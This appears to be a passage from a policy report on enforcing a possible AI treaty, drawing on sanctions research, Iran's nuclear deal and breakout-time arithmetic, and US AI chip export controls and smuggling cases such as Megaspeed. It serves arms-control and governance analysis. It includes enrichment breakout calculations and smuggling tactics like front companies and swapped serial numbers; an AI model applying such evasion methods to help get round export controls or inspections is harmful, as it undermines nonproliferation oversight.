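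In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition of the study, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of those successes, or about 4% of all the cases. He argued that in 18 of the others the target had yielded to military force or lost a war, and that in eight it had not conceded. Another six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, and three were too unclear to judge.

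Pape counted sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side wanted after it threatened or imposed them, and no more credible explanation existed. This is a reasonable test of whether sanctions can replace war. Kimberly Elliott, one of the study's original researchers, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that governments often combine sanctions with force, and that sanctions can still contribute to the result. If an army loses a war after sanctions leave it short of fuel, Elliott could call the sanctions a partial success, while Pape would credit the army that won.

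Both studies also contain little about cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) lists 1,412 cases and records threats separately from imposed sanctions. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that targets made larger concessions then than after sanctions had begun. A government that would give in to sanctions has good reason to do so before they harm it.

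An invented example shows how much this can distort the figures. Suppose 100 governments start work on a bomb, and 60 stop when other countries threaten sanctions. Those countries then sanction the other 40, and four more stop. Imposed sanctions would have a success rate of only 10%, although threats and sanctions together had stopped 64 programmes.

Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that countries that depended on American trade and protection had the most to lose from sanctions, so many of them never started a weapons programme or gave one up early. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea and Taiwan backed down under American pressure. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose. However, researchers cannot easily count programmes that governments never started, and security guarantees may explain some of the restraint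 that Miller attributes to sanctions.

### Sanctions and withdrawal under an AI treaty

This evidence favours agreeing on sanctions before anyone breaks an AI treaty. Sanctions usually take years to have their full effect, while a training run can take months, so cutting off chips and cloud services would do little against a country that already had the hardware. Sanctions also might not keep a determined government short of money. At an assumed $30,000 per AI chip, the $2.4 billion from the Binance theft would buy 80,000 chips, although the buyer would still have to smuggle them in and power them.

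A withdrawal clause like Article X would be especially risky. Suppose a country legally builds a large computing cluster that could finish a forbidden training run in four months. The other members would have seven months to stop the run if the country gave three months' notice before starting it, but only four if it started on the day it gave notice. A longer notice period would help only if the country obeyed it. The treaty could instead require a departing member to switch off its largest clusters before the notice period began, or keep some essential component under joint control from the start. Either would be hard to negotiate, because governments would have to give up some control over their own computers.

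The threat of force would also be weaker than it was against North Korea in 1994, because the United States and China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. If either broke the treaty, the other parties would immediately face the danger that North Korea's opponents faced only after 2006.

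## Iran's nuclear programme and breakout time

In 2015 Iran and six other governments (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) tried to set in advance how much time there would be to detect a violation and respond. Their agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme. By May 2025 American intelligence estimated that breakout would probably take less than a week. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June and attacked again in 2026. Inspectors have not been able to account for the enriched uranium since.

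### How to calculate breakout time

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards and operators can draw off gas with more uranium-235. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in chains called cascades.

Most of the work comes at the start. For each atom of uranium-235, natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238. About 28 are left at 3.5% enrichment, a typical level for power-station fuel, four at 20% and fewer than one at 60%. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

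work = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

The calculation also needs a finish line. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. A skilled designer could manage with less. Breakout time is then

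breakout time = work left / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, does about 0.9 units a year. The table applies the formula to 5,060 of these machines, the number the 2015 deal allowed Iran to run.

| Starting uranium | Uranium-235 left in waste | Amount needed | Work left (units) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 0.3% | 6,100 kg | 5,400 | 14 months |
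| 3.5% | 0.7% | 890 kg | 1,500 | 4 months |
| 20% | 2% | 140 kg | 340 | 27 days |
| 60% | 5% | 43 kg | 86 | 7 days |

A country with a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% has already done more than 98% of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Limits on centrifuges therefore achieve little without limits on the stockpile.

Real operators would also lose time rearranging pipes and fixing faults. After enrichment, they would have to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon, which could take from a few months to more than a year. Breakout estimates usually leave this stage out because a small team could do it in a secret workshop, so enrichment at a known plant is the last step outsiders can be fairly sure of seeing.

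### Timely detection

The IAEA's inspection agreements set a goal of "timely detection", meaning that inspectors should discover the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material before a state could make a bomb from it. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

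These periods roughly match the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. For highly enriched uranium, the estimate is one to three weeks. Inspectors who met their goal exactly could leave governments no time to respond. The negotiators of the 2015 deal also wanted governments to have time to decide and act.

### The 2015 deal

In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, which Iran had built in secret. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which imposed sanctions. Sanctions and sabotage, including the Stuxnet computer worm, slowed the programme but did not stop it. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. With 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and enough uranium enriched to 3.5%, the formula gives a breakout time of two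 months, close to the American government's estimate of two to three months.

The JCPOA changed both halves of the calculation. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and agreed to enrich with only 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz for ten years. It agreed not to enrich above 3.67% for 15 years, or to keep more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, and shipped about 11 tonnes of material to Russia. The 300 kilograms of gas contained some 203 kilograms of uranium. Starting with that and natural uranium, Iran would have needed about 4,400 units of work for one bomb:

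4,400 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years

If Iran had given up the same centrifuges but kept its old stockpile of enriched uranium, breakout would have taken only about four months. The deal also kept Iran from producing plutonium for a bomb for the time being. Iranian engineers removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete.

#### Continuous monitoring

IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the second of which was built into a mountain, every day. Instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously, and electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened stored equipment. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access to undeclared sites.

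Inspectors were to monitor the production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of key centrifuge parts for 20. To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would have had to obtain both the uranium and the centrifuges without using the known mines and workshops.

#### Disputed sites

If inspectors suspected secret work at an undeclared site, the JCPOA gave them and Iran 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a commission of Iran, the other six governments and the European Union had seven days to settle the dispute. Five of its eight members could require access, so Iran, China and Russia could not together block access. Iran then had three more days to comply, making 24 in all.

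Critics thought 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling a centrifuge workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the samples still revealed enriched uranium. Traces of uranium are very hard to remove. But Iranian scientists could have moved computers or equipment for testing explosives well within 24 days.

The timetable was also useful only if governments were willing to invoke it. In January 2020 the IAEA asked under the Additional Protocol to visit two sites where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran agreed only on August 26, after pressure from the agency's board. Inspectors then took samples at the first site, Crisis Group reported. Neither the IAEA nor the governments ever used the 24-day procedure.

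#### Snapback

Iran's negotiating partners expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions after a violation, so they reversed the usual voting procedure. Any of the six governments could notify the UN Security Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that had made the complaint could veto that resolution.

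The parties first had to try to resolve the dispute among themselves, which could take 35 days. The whole process took about 65 days if there was no extension. The right to use snapback expired on October 18, 2025.

#### Why a year?

American officials argued that a breakout time of one year would let them detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond to it. If inspectors noticed unusual enrichment after two weeks and governments started the snapback process at once, UN sanctions would return 79 days after the enrichment began. Iran would then still need a little over nine months to produce enough uranium for a bomb. An air strike would take far less time to prepare.

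Sanctions rarely change a government's policy in nine months, so most of this time would have been useful for negotiating under the threat of force. The one-year target was a political judgment about how much time governments needed, and no calculation showed that eight months would be too few or that 15 would be better. In an April 2015 interview with NPR, President Barack Obama acknowledged that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as the limits expired and Iran brought in better centrifuges.

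### From a year to less than a week

The limits took effect in January 2016. The IAEA confirmed in its reports that Iran was respecting them, except for twice slightly exceeding the cap on heavy water, which some reactors use. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, objecting to its expiry dates and that it did not limit Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The United States reimposed sanctions later that year.

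Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried and failed to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the extra monitoring, and in April it began enriching to 60%.

| Date | Iran's position | American estimate of breakout |
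|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | About 10,000 centrifuges running | 2 to 3 months |
| 2016 to mid-2019 | Within the deal's limits | About 12 months |
| Early 2021 | Enriching to 20% | 3 to 4 months |
| February 2023 | Growing stock at 60% | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | About 400 kg at 60% | Probably less than a week |

Governments could watch most of this happen because inspectors continued to measure the declared stockpile. The deal was designed to counter a sudden dash, but Iran moved in steps over almost six years, and no step provoked a response strong enough to reverse it. Iranian leaders could present each step as an answer to American sanctions and offer to undo it if the sanctions ended. The United States and Iran negotiated in 2021 and 2022 to restore the deal but failed to agree.

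A short breakout time did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

The United States had meanwhile lost its claim to snapback. When it tried to trigger the procedure in August 2020, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany started the process on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. The old UN resolutions applied again from September 28, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Snapback worked as designed, but it came six years after Iran's first breach and after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Russia and China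 also disputed the result, and the procedure could not make them enforce sanctions they considered invalid.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined on June 22, attacking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

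The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in a leaked early assessment that the bombing had delayed the programme by only a few months. About a week later, the Pentagon put the delay at up to about two years. The delay is hard to judge partly because the attacks also ended the inspections. The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety by the end of June, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

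In Cairo that September, Iran and the agency agreed on a plan for new inspections. On November 20, the board passed a resolution urging Iran to comply fully, with 19 of its 35 members in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day, ten weeks after making it.

By early 2026 the IAEA was relying partly on commercial satellite images. In February it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, according to its report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused, citing the earlier attacks and the threat of new ones.

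The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. The strikes damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy water production plant, but it remained largely unclear what had happened to the uranium. The IAEA's first report after three months of war contained no major change in its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*.

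A ceasefire began in April, and in June the US and Iran agreed on a memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed in July, before Iran had done so.

### Inspections and uranium in late 2026

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the first attacks began. By the agency's standard, this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, and the agency and Western governments think most of it survived (Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that a significant amount was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. In July, American officials described the stock as buried under the bombed sites (i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium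 handover* (2026)), but no inspector has checked either account.

Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities. In its June report, the IAEA listed 13 that the 2025 attacks had not affected, but inspectors had been able to visit only one of them, the Bushehr power station, during the reporting period. Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them.

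The board reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western sponsors said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency's rules required a referral after that finding, but the board had delayed it to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China voted against the referral, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

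Iran denies any breach and blames the loss of access on the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). Its ambassador to the IAEA said that inspectors could not safely access the bombed sites. The agency says it has long been ready to return and sees no technical obstacle. Iran's security concern is easier to understand, since an inspection could reveal to its attackers what had survived and where, but it does not explain why inspectors should stay away from undamaged research reactors.

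In November the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Talks between Iran and the United States had stalled over Iran's uranium stock. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment, according to an Al Arabiya report cited in webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iranian officials said they would discuss the uranium but would not send it abroad.

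### Did the deal work?

Defenders of the JCPOA can argue that it failed because the United States left while Iran was complying. Breakout time rose to about a year under the deal and stayed there for three and a half years, including more than a year after the US withdrawal. Iran produced uranium enriched to 60% only after the deal had broken down.

Critics reply that the deal only postponed the problem. Iran kept its centrifuges and its trained scientists, and could continue some research on better machines. The main cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026 and the caps on enrichment and stockpiles in January 2031. The deal also took effect without a full account of Iran's past weapons work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of records from that work, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared.

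The evidence supports the deal's defenders for the years when both sides kept to it. It cannot show what Iran would have done after the limits expired, because the United States withdrew more than seven years before the centrifuge cap was due to end. Governments might have negotiated an extension, or Iran might have built a large, legal enrichment industry with a breakout time of weeks.

Even by the more optimistic American estimate, the 2025 bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only about two years, and it caused inspectors to lose their view of the programme. Iran may now need longer to make a bomb than it did in May 2025, but other governments may also need longer to notice if it tries.

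### Sneak-out

Breakout calculations usually assume that a state enriches uranium at plants inspectors know about. In a "sneak-out", it uses a secret site instead. The number of declared centrifuges then matters much less than how long the site stays hidden, so a slow secret plant could be more dangerous than a fast one that inspectors visit every day.

Iran's record suggests that hiding a large enrichment plant is difficult. Outsiders discovered Natanz before it was enriching on a significant scale, and Western governments exposed Fordow in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching. But this record includes only sites that were found, so it cannot show how often concealment succeeds.

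The JCPOA made a sneak-out harder by monitoring mines and centrifuge workshops. Since 2021 Iran could have made centrifuges without inspectors counting them, and a stock of 60% uranium greatly reduces the number it would need. As an illustration, a single cascade of 174 advanced machines, each doing five units of work a year, could turn 43 kilograms of the missing uranium into enough for one bomb in about five weeks:

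86 / (174 × 5) ≈ 0.1 years

Such a cascade could fit in an ordinary industrial building. There is no public proof that Iran has one running, and Iran might have trouble digging out the uranium without being detected. But without inspections, nobody can give a reliable breakout time for Iran in late 2026.

### Why an AI clock is harder to calculate

The designers of an AI treaty could copy the JCPOA's method of deciding how much time a response needs and limiting equipment and material accordingly. The nearest equivalent of a uranium stockpile would be permitted AI models just below the legal limit, since a violator could start from one of them and skip most of the work. The treaty would therefore need to limit these models as well as chips, just as the JCPOA limited Iran's enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.

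Putting numbers on the window would be much harder, for several reasons:

- The IAEA can use 25 kilograms as a finish line. Governments have no agreed measure of when an AI system, or the lead it gives its owner, has become impossible to stop.
- The work needed to enrich uranium never changes, but better algorithms keep shortening AI training, and researchers may keep the best ones secret.
- Iran had to produce its 60% uranium over several years. A thief could copy a nearly finished AI model in hours, and the owner would still have the original.
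- Because AI chips are dual-use, officials would have to count much of the permitted capacity as well as anything hidden.
- Enriched uranium does not make centrifuges faster. AI systems can help with AI research, so a project might speed up as it went along.
- A state with enough uranium still has to build a weapon, which gives others some extra time. A developer might be able to use a finished AI system the same day.

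In an invented example, a country's computers can perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP a month, and experts think a forbidden system would take 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to build. The best estimate of breakout time is therefore 12 months. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from about five weeks to ten years. Researchers who estimate AI breakout times have to make assumptions about both the computing power available and the amount needed. To be confident of having a year to respond, a government would have to set limits strict enough that even the shortest plausible estimate was a year, which would also restrict far more work that is harmless.

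## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. China never agreed to these controls, so unlike the Iran deal, they test how well one government can restrict AI developers in another country by limiting their equipment. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably supplied about a third of the AI compute in China, and Chinese companies were legally renting more abroad. Even so, China had far less compute than the United States.

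### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. From October 2022 companies needed a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance limits, and BIS normally refused to grant one. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made slower versions for Chinese customers, so BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this provision the controls would achieve little, because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

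The controls have grown stricter over the long term, but only "in fits and starts", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some AI models |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits |
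| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

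The largest reversal concerned Nvidia's H200 chip, which President Trump had promised to let the company sell to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, BIS permitted the sales on January 13, and the next day Trump put a 25% import tariff on the chips that in effect served as an export fee. Requests to send such chips to China from a third country still faced a presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register (2026).

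By November 2026 BIS had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). If all of these were H200s, they would provide more compute than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Some approved chips may never be delivered, since China's government can tell its companies not to buy them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that once the chips are in China, American officials can hardly check whether buyers keep to the licence conditions.

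### Rented chips and the November rule

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them if it rents time on computers abroad. The Carnegie Endowment found in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. This was generally legal. BIS could have restricted it by attaching conditions to the chips' export licences, but it had rarely if ever done so.

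The rules on buying chips were already stricter than those on renting them. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips even at its foreign sites (Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). But a Chinese company that could not buy a cluster in Malaysia could still be the main customer of a cluster that another company owned.

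The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. At 40% of their top speed, they would need about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

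Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Operators of data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Unless the customer is an American company, exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

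Much depends on what the exporter knows, but a chip supplier may have no reliable way to find out who rents a foreign data centre, and a Chinese customer could hide behind a local company. Renting still does not in itself require a licence, though the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require one. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that cloud companies should have to verify their customers, as banks do, because otherwise the US government cannot know how much compute China is using or for what.

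### Few suppliers and many buyers

The controls look enforceable because a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the supply of AI chips. Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design most of the chips sold on the open market, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading designs. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies produce almost all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

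China has made little progress in these areas, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in such controls. But the CFR, an American foreign policy institute, likewise attributes the limits of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to controls on manufacturing equipment.

Officials can watch these few suppliers, as China did with carbon tetrachloride. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, so smuggling one would be very hard. AI chips are much easier to hide. Nvidia's products pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before reaching users, and a single server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits in a van.

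### Ways around the controls

In a typical scheme, a company outside China orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and passes them to brokers who ship them to China. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers through one such front company. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or use so many.

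Trade records sometimes point to a smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the roughly $3 billion difference as consistent with smuggling. Customs offices can also classify or value the same goods differently, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much was smuggled.

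Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. In testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described a trick that The Information had uncovered in December 2024. When smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who checked only the serial numbers would conclude that the original servers were still there.

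Once the chips are in China, dealers can advertise them openly, because selling them there is legal. American investigators therefore have to intercept the chips in transit, with no help from Chinese police or customs.

### How many chips smugglers moved

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 controlled chips into China during 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. The estimate combined press reports with market evidence such as online listings. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024, though sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same goods.

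Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) totals the diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had described by the end of 2025. They amount to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts newer and older chips by their computing power relative to one H100 chip. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many smugglers presumably escaped notice.

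The researchers therefore discounted the number of chips in the known cases and divided the result by the share of smuggling they thought had been detected. They had to guess this share, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and their guesses ranged from 10% to 80%. Suppose the known cases account for 200,000 chips that did reach China. If that is 80% of the smuggled chips, the true total is 250,000. If it is 25%, the total is 800,000, and if it is only 10%, the total is 2 million.

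As a check, the researchers made a separate estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sold. This method gave a central figure of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the court and press cases. They combined the two into an estimate of 660,000 through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's comparable estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The ranges overlap, but the estimates are not fully independent because both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on the CNAS work.

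All these figures cover only hardware inside China. By Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggling grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to newer and faster chips. The temporary H20 ban also encouraged smuggling. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China between April and July 2025.

### From shipment to charge

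Hao Global, a Houston company, illegally exported Nvidia chips from October 2024 to May 2025. On October 10, 2025, the company and its founder pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors made the case public in December, 14 months after the first shipments (The Cipher Brief). Epoch AI reports that, according to the plea deal, 1,776 of the chips probably reached China.

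The Supermicro case is much larger. Prosecutors, who announced the charges in early 2026, say that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges. Neither a hold nor a conviction recovers chips that are already in China, but officials can stop further deliveries while prosecutors are still collecting evidence, so the delay between a shipment and a charge can overstate how long officials took to act.

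#### Megaspeed

The most damaging case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia found equipment containing only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model does not rule out that none of the other 50,000 or so reached China.

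Those 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If one buyer had linked them all and run them at 40% of their top speed, they could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than four weeks. Smuggled chips are usually scattered among many buyers, which makes a run of this size harder, but a government project could collect them.

The official response took much longer. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement quoted in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials checked its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has also investigated whether Megaspeed falsely declared where servers were going,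 and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

On December 8, 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. They accuse Shao of working with Megaspeed to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026)). The indictment includes a photograph of Shao visiting an American manufacturer's California office in about January 2025 (The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026)). The charges came about 23 months after that visit and 18 months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

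Part of the delay may have been political. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. Even when it faces no veto and already has evidence, a government may delay enforcement to protect other interests. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)), which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation.

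#### Nvidia and the Chinese state

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. American officials say Alice Huang had contact with a Chinese intelligence agency. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and does not think he gave her confidential information. Beijing has denied that she was a spy (Stan, 2026, in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

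Shortly before the reinstatement, Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) described a much broader Chinese effort. It reported that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, had set up a working group under the ministry's chief, Chen Yixin, to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, and that the group also collected intelligence on the chip industry's supply chains. The public evidence does not show how many of the smuggled chips this effort obtained, or whether it had any connection with Megaspeed. Chinese officials have long said that the United States abuses national security arguments to justify the controls and uses them to hold China back.

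Export controls are harder to enforce when a state organizes the smuggling. A company's compliance staff can check a customer's address and accounts, but an intelligence service can set up a front company that passes those checks and pay for several that fail. It can also learn which shipments investigators are watching.

Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, its CEO, Jensen Huang, gave up this position: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its products move through the supply chain. He also disclosed that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres.

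Huang's answers did not establish who knew about the diversion, or when. In a private interview with House committees two days earlier, he had said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). Senators also want to hear from the government, and authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

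Whatever the investigations find, the affair exposes a weakness in relying on sellers to police their customers. Nvidia was well placed to notice the missing chips, since it knew what it had sold and could ask to see it, but it also had a financial reason not to look because it earned money from every sale. An AI treaty could give the sales records to an independent inspectorate that earns nothing from chip sales.

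### A small agency and chips that report their location

BIS has roughly 500 to 600 staff to oversee exports of chips and many other goods. Its budget was about $191 million a year in 2024 and 2025, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times that. For years the agency had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, through which many of the smuggled chips passed.

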